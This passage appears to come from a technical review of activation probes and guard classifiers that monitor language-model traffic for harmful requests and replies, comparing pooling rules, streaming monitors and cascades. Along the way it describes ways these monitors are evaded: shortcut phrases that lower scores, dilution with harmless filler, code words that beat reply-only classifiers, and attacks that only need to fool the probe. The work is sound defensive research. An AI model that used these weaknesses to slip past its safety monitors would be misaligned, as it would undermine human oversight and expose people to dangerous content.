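Even the full calculation holds every activation fixed, so it explains only the pooling step. If the activation for "purposes" reflects the word "jammer", leaving "jammer" out of the formula will have little effect, even though deleting it from the text could have a large one. Finding out which words caused a score requires editing the text and running the model again.

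Attention weights also can't show whether a probe has learned a shortcut. High weight on "research purposes" could reflect a sensible rule, since many people who ask about signal jammers for research mean no harm, but it could equally mean that anyone can lower the score by adding the phrase. A tester could find out by adding the phrase to clearly dangerous requests and checking whether the scores fall. McKenzie and colleagues' hand-written prompts suggest the scores would fall. Their probe could fail to flag a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering", and it gave a lower score to instructions for harassing people when a request for a Barcelona itinerary came first.

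## Long and multi-turn inputs

Most probes are trained on short, single messages. In use, they may have to find one dangerous sentence in an input that also contains a whole code repository, or follow a conversation that becomes dangerous only after many harmless turns. A probe can fail on such inputs even if it has learned no shortcut, because adding harmless text changes the result of pooling even when the dangerous words stay the same.

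### How length affects an average and a maximum

In the earlier worked example, ten telling tokens each had a value of +6 and a query logit of 5, which gives each of them 148.4 times the weight of an ordinary token with a value of −1. If the text also contains N ordinary tokens, the attention probe's score is

f = (8,905 − N) / (1,484 + N).

The attention probe's score is +3.2 with 990 ordinary tokens, falls to zero at about 8,900, and is −0.90 with 99,990. A mean probe's score turns negative after only 60 ordinary tokens, so attention helps a lot, but the attention probe's score also turns negative when the input is long enough.

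Taking the maximum token score has the opposite problem, because extra text can't lower the maximum but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token in a harmless text independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a text of S tokens raises a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^S, which is about 63% for a million tokens.

| Total tokens | Weight on the ten telling tokens | Attention score | Mean score | False alarm rate of a maximum on harmless text |
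|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | +3.20 | −0.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 13% | −0.09 | −0.99 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.5% | −0.90 | −1.00 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% | −0.99 | −1.00 | 63% |

Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, and code repeats itself, so the false alarm rate may grow more slowly with length than it would if tokens were independent. But taking the maximum score over tokens can still produce too many false alarms to be usable on long messages, even if it produces few on short ones.

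The attention probe could avoid dilution by learning a larger gap between the query logits of telling and ordinary tokens. If k telling tokens are to get at least a share c of the weight among N ordinary ones, the gap Δ must satisfy

Δ ≥ log(N/k) + log(c / (1 − c)).

In our example, the score stays positive if the telling tokens get at least one seventh of the weight. This requires a gap of 2.8 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 9.7 in a text of a million. Training on short texts does little to teach a probe the larger gap. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the required gap grows with the logarithm of the length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the logits stay within a fixed range, every token's weight must shrink towards zero as tokens are added.

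Both papers are about attention inside language models, where researchers have also tried remedies. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes multiplying every logit by a constant times log N, so that the gap grows with the length of the text. If we choose the constant to leave our 1,000-token example unchanged, the score at 100,000 tokens rises from −0.90 to about +1.1. In a probe, however, each new token would change the relative weights of all the earlier ones, so the two running numbers per head would no longer be enough to update the score. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with a function that gives tokens with low logits a weight of exactly zero. Once the gap passes a fixed size, extra ordinary tokens have no effect.

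### Dilution in guard models

Dilution also affects language models that classify text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They hid short labelled texts in harmless Wikipedia passages. As the total length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe texts the models caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe texts they classified correctly barely changed.

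To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues made a second set in which copies of the unsafe text filled the whole input. Detection fell from 85% to 68% on this set, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. So length lowers detection on its own, but dilution causes most of the drop seen with harmless filler.

The simplest remedy tested is to cut the text into chunks, classify each one separately and flag the whole text if any chunk is unsafe. For texts of 32,768 words, using 256-word chunks raised the average F1 score for unsafe texts (a combined measure of precision and detection rate) from 40 to 78 across six models.

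This rule takes the maximum over chunks, so the chance of a false positive grows with the number of chunks. A text of 32,768 words has 128 such chunks, and if a model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chunks, it will flag 12% of harmless texts of that length. The main experiment probably understates this problem, because Chen and colleagues removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a set of guard models flagged. Still, a version of the method that adapts the chunk size to the text also raised F1 by 12 to 24 points when the filler was real conversations, code or Chinese text.

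### MultiMax and rolling attention

Kramár and colleagues applied the same idea to probes, on a much smaller scale. Their MultiMax probe has no queries. Each head h has one value vector v_h, scores every token and keeps only the highest score:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j).

Here y_j is token j's activation after the shared MLP. Each head uses only one token, so harmless text can't dilute the evidence. But each head's maximum tends to rise with length, even on harmless text. If a head's scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million averages 4.9. These increases add up across ten heads, so a threshold that suits short messages may be far too low for long ones.

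Their max-of-rolling-means attention probe, which I'll call rolling attention, combines a maximum with local averaging. Unlike McKenzie and colleagues' rolling rule, it uses windows of ten tokens and weights the tokens by attention. For a window that ends at token t, the score of one head is

A_t = Σ_j exp(q · y_j) (v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j), with both sums over j = t − 9, …, t.

The probe outputs the highest window score, max_t A_t. It has ten heads by default, but the published formula covers only one, so it doesn't show whether the probe adds up the heads before or after taking the maximum.

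A window's score doesn't depend on the length of the text. In our example, ten telling tokens in a row fill one window and score +6, whether the text has twenty tokens or a million. If the telling tokens are far apart, each shares its window with nine ordinary tokens but gets 94% of the weight, so the score is still +5.6.

Averaging within each window reduces the effect of isolated errors. Suppose a harmless token has a value of +6 but the same query logit, 0, as the other nine tokens in its window, whose values sum to −9. MultiMax gives the text a score of +6, while the best window scores only (6 − 9) / 10 = −0.3. With windowed averaging, the error matters only if the token also has a high query logit. False alarms can still become more common as the number of windows grows, but they start from a lower rate.

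### The AlphaEvolve design

Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. An early success was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head, even though the starting program contained no maximum.

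The best design from the end of the search works as follows:

1. It normalises each activation and passes it through an MLP, which gives a vector h_j for token j.
2. It computes several scores for the token and multiplies each by a gate: V_j = (W_p h_j) ⊙ softplus(W_g h_j). The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is always positive.
3. For each score, it keeps the maximum over all tokens and the minimum with its sign reversed.
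4. A final layer of learned weights combines these numbers into one total.

Like the query in an attention probe, the gate makes some tokens count for more than others. But the gates don't have to add up to 1, so a token's gated score stays the same however many other tokens the text has. Keeping the minimum as well as the maximum lets the probe use what could be its strongest evidence that a text is harmless. Training penalizes large weights, and a second penalty pushes the projections in W_p to differ from one another.

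AlphaEvolve trained each candidate probe on short texts but judged it partly by its errors on long validation texts. Kramár and colleagues describe these validation texts inconsistently. Both the main text and the appendix include long attacks, but the main text excludes long harmless inputs, while the appendix gives them a weight of 40. In either case, the probe learned its weights only from short texts, but the search used long texts to help choose its design. Kramár and colleagues argue that contamination was not significant because the design also did well on a different model and different data. Those data were short academic texts, so they can't show whether the search fitted the design to this kind of long input.

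### Results on Gemini by condition

The table compares the main probe designs, applied to Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations, with Flash itself as a prompted classifier. None of these probes were trained on long inputs. The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

| Condition | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling attention | AlphaEvolve | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
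| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |
| Long programming requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
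| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 5.35% | 2.64% | 2.53% | 2.04% |

Adversarially rewritten inputs remain a weakness of every classifier in the table.

The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless requests, as we would expect from dilution. Over hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, every text's score moves towards the average for code, which is harmless. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe suffers from "overtriggering" on long inputs, which would mean false alarms, but their results show missed attacks. A few lines later, they explain that MultiMax prevents dilution of the signal,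 which agrees with the results.

Kramár and colleagues chose rolling attention for their further experiments. It missed 3.0% of long attacks at a false positive rate of 1.23%. When they resampled the training seeds, it had a lower weighted error than the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of the resamples.

That advantage comes entirely from long attacks. If we leave out both long conditions and keep the same weights, the weighted error is about 2.5% for the plain attention probe and about 2.7% for rolling attention. On this evidence, an operator that never receives very long inputs would have no reason to prefer rolling attention. AlphaEvolve's design has an error of about 2.1% on the same calculation, so it may also have some advantage on short texts.

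Taking the maximum token score works only if training has kept the scores of harmless tokens low. The next table shows different combinations of training rule and inference rule.

| Rule in training | Rule in use | Heads | Long harmless texts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 10 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 20 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 2.74% |
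| Rolling attention | MultiMax | 10 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.50% |
| Rolling attention | MultiMax | 20 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 4.50% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 10 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 20 | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Attention | MultiMax | 10 | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.93% |

An attention probe can give a harmless token a high value with almost no effect on its output, provided the query gives that token almost no weight. If the operator then drops the queries and takes the maximum, those high values determine the result, which explains the last row. Rolling attention probably avoids much of this because training lowers the score of the highest-scoring window in each harmless text, so fewer harmless tokens keep a high value.

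The jump from 7.8% to 82.1% when MultiMax goes from ten heads to twenty is harder to interpret. More heads mean more maxima to add up, but Kramár and colleagues also found that MultiMax probes vary much more between training seeds than the other probes, and each row is for a single selected seed. Because of this variation, they preferred rolling attention to the version in the third row, even though that version had a lower error.

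### Small test sets and conflicting counts

The published rates for multi-turn hard negatives are all multiples of 1/61, which implies a test set of 61 conversations. The attention probe's 3.3% would then be two false alarms and rolling attention's 11.5% would be seven, so the difference could be due to chance.

The number of long attacks in the test set is unclear. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 in one table, but their appendix reports that only 436 remained in total after they removed those that matched the training data. The rates in their results fit neither number but do fit 231 attacks, of which the attention probe would have missed 203, rolling attention 7, AlphaEvolve's design 11 and Flash 14. The gap between 203 and 7 is far too large to be chance, but the order of rolling attention, AlphaEvolve's design and Flash is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for rolling attention's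 miss rate, assuming 231 attacks, runs from about 1.5% to 6%.

The long attacks also cover only three positions, since Kramár and colleagues put each request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository. In Chen and colleagues' tests, guard models caught unsafe text more often near either end of the input than in the middle. A probe's pooling formula doesn't favor any position unless it includes a position bias, but the language model that produces the activations may.

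### Training on long inputs

An operator can also keep the plain attention probe and train it on long texts. When Kramár and colleagues did this, the share of long attacks missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, with a false positive rate of 1.2% on long harmless requests. The weighted error was 2.38%, the lowest of any probe they tested. The attention formula can therefore work on a million tokens if the probe learns a large enough gap in the logits during training.

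Training on long texts required 22 times the resources of training on short texts, mainly because of the volume of data. For a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, the activations of a million-token text at one layer take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a thousand texts of that length would take up 16 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit the full set in their accelerators' memory and had to build a system that loads it in pieces.

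A factor of 22 would make a search through 2,500 designs take a great deal of compute. But training a single probe takes little, so a company that serves million-token inputs could probably accept the increase for the final version.

The 2.38% also isn't strictly comparable with the other results. The probe's two error rates on long inputs don't fit the test-set sizes that match the other rows, so Kramár and colleagues probably tested it on different long texts, perhaps because they had used some of the originals for training. Even if it were comparable, 2.38% is too close to the 2.50% to 2.64% of the best probes trained on short texts to rank them. The comparison still shows that a better pooling rule can work about as well as training on long texts, at least for this kind of padding.

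### Tests by other researchers

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) compared how well MultiMax and a small neural network on the average activation detected personal information inserted into documents of 2,048 tokens. MultiMax was 100% accurate and the network was 72% accurate, which fits the dilution argument. However, there were only 100 test documents, and the two probes used different layers of the model. The result shows that MultiMax can find a short passage, but the training and test documents were the same length, so it does not show whether MultiMax works on texts longer than those in training.

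*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) varied answer length in a different task, detecting false statements in a model's answers. On Mistral-Nemo, max pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUROC when the limit per answer rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Each limit had its own set of training answers, and the set for the longer limit had only 69 answers with false statements.

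The most direct outside test of rolling attention gave mixed results. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) compared it with mean, softmax and plain attention probes on three open models. They measured AUROC only over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with the rates on a logarithmic scale. On McKenzie and colleagues' six high-stakes datasets, whose texts average about 300 tokens, plain attention beat rolling attention in 15 of the 18 model-dataset pairs. Rolling attention also had no advantage on short Gemini inputs in the recalculation above.

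For requests about chemical weapons, whether rolling or plain attention did better depended on which harmless texts were used. With real user messages, rolling attention led by 10 to 20 points on the Llama and Qwen models. With most of the textbook and research chemistry datasets, plain attention did better on Llama, and results on Qwen were mixed.

He and colleagues argue that maximum and softmax pooling rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so a technical term can cause a false alarm in a harmless expert conversation. They instead average the scores within windows of 16 tokens, then average the eight highest window scores. During training, they also penalize uneven window scores on harmless texts. In the chemistry tests on Llama, the full method scored 81.7, compared with 70.1 for rolling attention.

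Requiring eight windows is a weak safeguard because the windows overlap. One token with a very high score raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it, and those could easily include the eight highest. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method still gives false alarms on long professional conversations full of technical terms. Their weapons-related texts average about 3,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about inputs hundreds of times longer.

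### Conversations with many turns

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that each turn of a multi-turn attack can look harmless alone, with the intent apparent only from the direction of the whole conversation. A classifier that reads each message separately will miss such cases, whatever its pooling rule.

A probe can do better because the activations for the latest message also carry information from earlier turns, provided the model has processed them together. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), directions for harmfulness separated attacks from harmless conversations best when the activations came from the full conversation, and removing the history generally lowered AUROC. Separation was also better in middle and late turns than in early ones. The paper acknowledges that this may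 be partly because later turns tend to state the harmful request more openly.

Rolling attention missed fewer multi-turn attacks on Gemini than the plain attention probe did (26.3% against 35.9%), even though its windows cover only ten tokens. The windows don't have to span several turns if the language model has already brought the earlier context into the later tokens. The mean probe missed 63.3% of the attacks, which may be because averaging over the whole conversation can dilute an openly harmful request at the end with the harmless turns before it.

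All the probes with a low false positive rate missed many multi-turn attacks. Training the attention probe on long single requests lowered its miss rate only to 29.3%, so this training doesn't help much with conversations. Among the prompted language models, Flash missed 13.5% of the attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 20.9%, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 27.4%.

The classifiers that missed the fewest attacks also flagged the most harmless conversations. The attention-trained probe that switched to MultiMax missed 2.7% of multi-turn attacks but flagged 70% of the multi-turn hard negatives. A probe that takes the maximum of a moving average of token scores missed 5.4% and flagged 75%. Flash missed 13.5% and flagged 19.7%, a higher false positive rate on those conversations than that of any probe in the main table. Because their false positive rates differ, the miss rates alone can't show which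 classifier recognises these attacks best.

Training data may be the main limit here, since Kramár and colleagues had only 41 multi-turn attacks to train on. A probe could also learn to recognise the harmless training conversations by their abrupt changes of subject, since they consist of separate exchanges joined together. Storing more multi-turn examples of both classes would take little space, because such conversations are far shorter than a code repository. However, Kramár and colleagues didn't report how the miss rate changes with the number of multi-turn examples.

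## Scoring a reply while it is being written

In nearly all the tests so far, the probe scored a complete text. But a chat service usually shows a reply as the model writes it, so if a monitor scores only the complete reply, the user has already seen it. To prevent this, the monitor has to score the unfinished reply after every token and decide each time whether to stop the model from writing more.

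The training labels are poorly suited to scoring a partial reply, because each one describes a whole exchange (the user's message and the model's reply). Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two exchanges with the same harmless beginning, only one of which becomes harmful. If training applies the exchange's label to every token, the shared beginning is labelled harmful (1) in one exchange and harmless (0) in the other. Cross-entropy then pushes the probe's score for that beginning towards 0.5, even though it contains nothing harmful.

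As with a maximum over tokens, each new token adds another chance of a false alarm. In their paper on *Kelp*, a streaming monitor from Alibaba, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a single false positive halts the reply. If errors were independent across tokens, keeping false alarms to 0.1% of 500-token replies would require a false positive rate of 0.0002% per token. Even with correlated errors, a threshold chosen for complete texts could be far too low.

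### The moving-average probe

An earlier Anthropic probe already scored texts token by token, though it read only prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, designed it to reduce dilution in long prompts. They trained an ordinary mean probe and changed only how they used it. The probe gives each token a score s_t between 0 and 1, then updates a moving average:

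E_t = λ s_t + (1 − λ) E_{t−1}, with E_0 = 0 and λ = 0.5.

The final score is the highest value that E_t reaches. In E_t, the latest token has half the weight and the latest four together have 94%, so this is close to the highest score of any single token.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about biological weapons. They measured detection at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The mean probe did worse than their smallest separate classifier, which needs about 0.6% of the guarded model's computation. With the moving average, the probe did better than a classifier that needs about 2% of that computation and worse than one that needs about 9%.

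The moving average did badly in the Gemini tests. Kramár and colleagues found that it missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless programming requests, in addition to its many false alarms on multi-turn hard negatives. Its weighted error was 8.6%, higher than even the mean probe's. A probe trained on averages can still give a few harmless tokens very high scores, and those tokens raise the moving average.

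Two differences may have made the Gemini version worse than the original. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues penalized large weights 100 times as strongly as they did for their last-token probes, because single-token scores vary more than averages. The Gemini experiments used weight decay, which also penalizes large weights, but it was too weak to have much effect. The formula Kramár and colleagues give also averages raw totals instead of scores between 0 and 1, so one extreme token can raise the average by any amount, rather than by at most 0.5 as in the original.

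### Smoothing and a weighted loss

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is also linear, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained it for streaming. It joins a token's activations from every layer into one long vector, ψ_t, and computes the total z_t = w · ψ_t + b. They also made two changes to the training.

The first is logit smoothing, which replaces each total with the average over the latest M tokens:

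z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M, with M = 16.

Averaging over a 16-token window cuts the effect of an isolated high total to a sixteenth. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window, so the system stores one number instead of sixteen. If token errors are independent, a moving average with λ = 0.12 reduces noise about as much as a 16-token window, while one with λ = 0.5 reduces it only as much as a 3-token window.

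Smoothing also delays the alarm. Suppose each harmless token scores −4, each harmful token scores +3, and the threshold is 0. The window's average becomes positive after ten harmful tokens. A moving average becomes positive after seven with λ = 0.12 and after two with λ = 0.5. This delay seems acceptable because ten tokens of a long set of instructions probably reveal little.

The other change is a softmax-weighted loss. Instead of counting every position equally, training uses

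L = Σ_t ω_t · CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where ω_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_u exp(z̄_u / τ).

CE is the cross-entropy loss, y is the label of the whole exchange, and the temperature τ is 1. The sums start at the first full window. Positions where the probe is most confident of harm get the most weight, whatever the label. The table compares this loss with an ordinary average for two invented exchanges of 100 positions each.

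| Exchange | Smoothed totals | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 at −4, 10 at +3 | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 99 at −4, 1 at +3 | 0.05 | 2.80 |

The ordinary loss heavily penalises the probe for treating the first 90 positions of the harmful exchange as harmless, although they may well be harmless. The weighted loss gives those positions almost no weight. In the harmless exchange, it puts 92% of the weight on the single false alarm. The weighted loss therefore treats a label of 1 as meaning that harm appears somewhere in the exchange, and a label of 0 as meaning that it appears nowhere. It doesn't reward the probe for raising the alarm early.

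### How this differs from attention

The loss weights come from a softmax, like attention weights, but they apply to losses and are used only during training. The trained probe is a linear probe with a moving average, whereas an attention probe still uses its learned query to weight tokens when deployed.

The linear probe can't give extra weight to a harmless-looking token that clarifies an alarming one, so it relies on the language model having already encoded that clarification in the activations. But a long harmless conversation can't dilute the probe's score, because older tokens soon lose their influence on it.

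The softmax probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested has no query either, but it uses its weights to produce one score for a complete text, both in training and in deployment.

### Testing the loss and the layers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured how many attacks each classifier missed, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the classifiers' training data.

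The probe let through the most attacks without smoothing or weighting. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. The combination also beat two losses based on the highest score so far. Those losses match how a monitor stops a reply, but they can be hard to optimise because only the highest-scoring position may receive a gradient. A smoothing window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

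When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and using fewer layers consistently raised that rate. The probe nearly matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and let through fewer attacks than a separate classifier about a third that size. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat may not hold for chemists.

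These experiments don't compare the probe with an attention probe. Comparing it with published results wouldn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra layers, because the attention probes in most other studies use only one layer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their attack success rate may also be an underestimate. They count an attack as stopped if the probe raises an alarm at any point, even if the harmful information has already appeared.

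### Cost and production results

A linear probe on L layers, with d numbers per activation, needs 2Ld operations per token. For Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use L = 46 and d = 4,096, which gives 376,832 operations. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many. The comparison would hardly change if the guarded model were several times larger.

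Training with every layer is less convenient because activations from 46 layers take 46 times as much storage as those from one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that moving so much data took longer than recomputing it, so they recomputed the activations during training and tested several probes on them at once. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk for single-layer probes.

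Anthropic's final system runs the probe on every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. In a trial on production traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

The next table compares this system with three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

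| System | Added computation, last generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

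The last three systems all read the reply together with the prompt. Attackers had beaten the reply-only classifier by telling the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. A probe on the guarded model gets the context from the prompt without extra work.

Anthropic's public summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, puts the new system's added compute at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the original system. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

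The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-classifier system, we would expect 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The refusal rate also improved less than the paper's main comparison suggests, because that comparison uses the 0.38% published for the original system. Anthropic's later version of that system refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

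### Other labels and stopping rules

Training with a weighted loss does not require specifying which tokens are harmful. Some other monitors estimate where the harm begins. Li and colleagues train theirs to treat the first ten tokens of every reply as harmless and to give the last ten the label of the whole reply. For the tokens in between, they penalise changes in the score, especially decreases. This method mislabels the opening tokens of a reply that is harmful from its first words.

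Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, allow the starting point to vary. For token t of a harmful reply, the training target is

q_t = β + (1 − β) c_t.

Here c_t is the share of the score's total increase that had happened by token t, based on the monitor's scores in the previous pass through the data. At first β is 1, so every token gets the reply's label. Then β falls so the targets follow the estimated onset. The method needs no token labels, but if the monitor's score rises at a harmless word early in training, the new targets will reinforce that mistake.

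A stopping rule can also require more than one alarm. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops a reply only after detecting k harmful tokens. *TrajGuard* (2026) smooths its scores and waits for three consecutive steps above the threshold before calling a second model. It sets the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on harmless text. If a rule stops at the first alarm, an operator should take that percentile over the highest score in each harmless reply to limit false alarms to 0.5% of such replies. Taking it over individual steps could allow many more false alarms.

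Tests of a streaming monitor should also measure when it raises the alarm. *SentGuard* (2026), which uses a separate model to check replies sentence by sentence, reports that it first flagged replies as unsafe after reading between 5% and 27% of the text, depending on the benchmark. But an early alarm is correct only if the text so far justifies it. A monitor that flags any reply to a suspicious question would appear very fast, so the test needs labels for where the harmful content starts.

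### What an attention probe would need

An attention probe can update its score after each token by storing two numbers per head, but it reacts slowly after a long harmless beginning. In the earlier worked example, two telling tokens are enough to make the score positive after 990 ordinary tokens, but 113 are needed after 100,000. The probe could therefore miss a short harmful passage late in a long conversation, or flag it only after the user has read it.

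Restricting attention to a short window would keep the delay constant. Kramár and colleagues note that their rolling attention probe can run this way by storing the scores in the current ten-token window and the highest window score so far. But they say they didn't study flagging a reply partway through.

The training would also have to change. One option is to compute the attention score after every token of each training reply and apply the softmax-weighted loss to those scores. This would train the query on unfinished replies without penalizing it for scoring the harmless beginning of a harmful reply as harmless. The builder would still need to set the threshold using the highest running score in each harmless reply.

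A literature search found no study that tested an attention probe for harmful content on partial replies. Li et al. and Wei et al. use attention pooling to summarise the prompt, but they track the reply with a recurrent network, which updates a stored memory at each token.

The closest test is in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which predicted a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions while the model was still reasoning. The researchers trained attention probes on randomly chosen opening portions of the reasoning, then scored every position. The probes worked on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models, whereas ordinary linear probes did little better than chance. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on an easier benchmark and 30% on a harder one, with similar accuracy.

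This shows that an attention probe can learn to read unfinished text, but the task differs from safety monitoring. The probe forecasts the final answer, so that answer is the right label for every beginning. A safety probe trained the same way would forecast whether a reply will become harmful, and it might stop a reply that is still harmless because similar beginnings often lead to harmful ones. The linear probes also appear to have used single tokens, so the result doesn't show that attention works better than a moving average.

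*ROM* (2026) combines attention with a recurrent memory to detect when a model has reasoned longer than it needs to. It computes a new query from each token, so the attention step takes more computation as the text grows, and it must store about four kilobytes per token. The authors added the memory because token-by-token scores can be noisy near the point where overthinking begins. An attention probe for harmful replies may give similarly noisy scores where a reply turns harmful, and smoothing them would be a much simpler remedy to try first.

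## Combining the probe with a language model and keeping it in service

A probe needs very little computation but makes more mistakes than the best language-model classifiers. In a cascade, the probe scores every request, and the language model classifies only the ones that the probe doesn't classify confidently. Kramár and colleagues trace this method to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, whose simple first stage rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

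### Two thresholds and a million requests

The cascade in the Gemini study has a lower and an upper threshold. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. The language model classifies requests with scores in between.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Classifying one request costs $0.001 with the language model and a ten-thousandth of that with the probe. The probe's scores are distributed as follows.

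| Probe score | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests | Language-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | 50 | 979,450 | 0 |
| Between the thresholds | 600 | 19,400 | 20,000 |
| Above the upper threshold | 350 | 150 | 0 |

Running the language model on every request would cost $1,000. The cascade costs about a fiftieth as much, with $0.10 for the probe and $20 for the language model. A probe ten times as expensive would raise the total to only $21, so the cost depends almost entirely on the share of requests that the probe defers.

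If the language model catches 90% of the dangerous requests it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches 890 dangerous requests and raises 1,120 false alarms. The 50 dangerous requests below the lower threshold never reach the language model, so the cascade couldn't catch more than 95% even if the language model made no mistakes. This means an attacker only has to fool the probe. Random checks of cleared requests won't reveal many of these misses, since a sample of 10,000 would contain about 0.5 of them on average, so the operator has to test the lower threshold with known attacks.

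The upper threshold saves very little money when dangerous requests are rare. Removing it would send 500 more requests to the language model, at a cost of $0.50. The model would clear about 142 of the 150 false alarms among them, but it would also wrongly clear about 35 of the 350 dangerous requests. Whether to remove the threshold therefore depends on whether false alarms or missed dangerous requests matter more.

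### A band around the median

McKenzie and colleagues rank a set of texts by probe score and send the k% closest to the median to a language model. With k = 20, these are the texts between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Each of these texts gets the average of the probe's and the language model's scores, and the rest keep the probe's score. They centre the band on the median rather than on a score of 0.5 because the probe's scores were poorly calibrated. They also tried sending the texts with the highest or lowest scores, and replacing the probe's score instead of averaging, but the median band with averaging worked most consistently.

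When a language model beat the probe on its own, the cascade typically matched the model's AUROC with a half to a third of the computation. For example, a cascade that ran a fine-tuned Llama-8B on 40% of texts did as well as running the model on all of them. The exception was the prompted Llama-70B, which no cascade beat, though some came close with much less computation.

Some of these savings come from averaging the probe's output with the language model's. A fine-tuned Gemma-1B did worse than the probe, but combining the two beat either one alone, presumably because they make different mistakes. Because the comparison is between a language model alone and an average of two classifiers, it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right texts to send to the language model.

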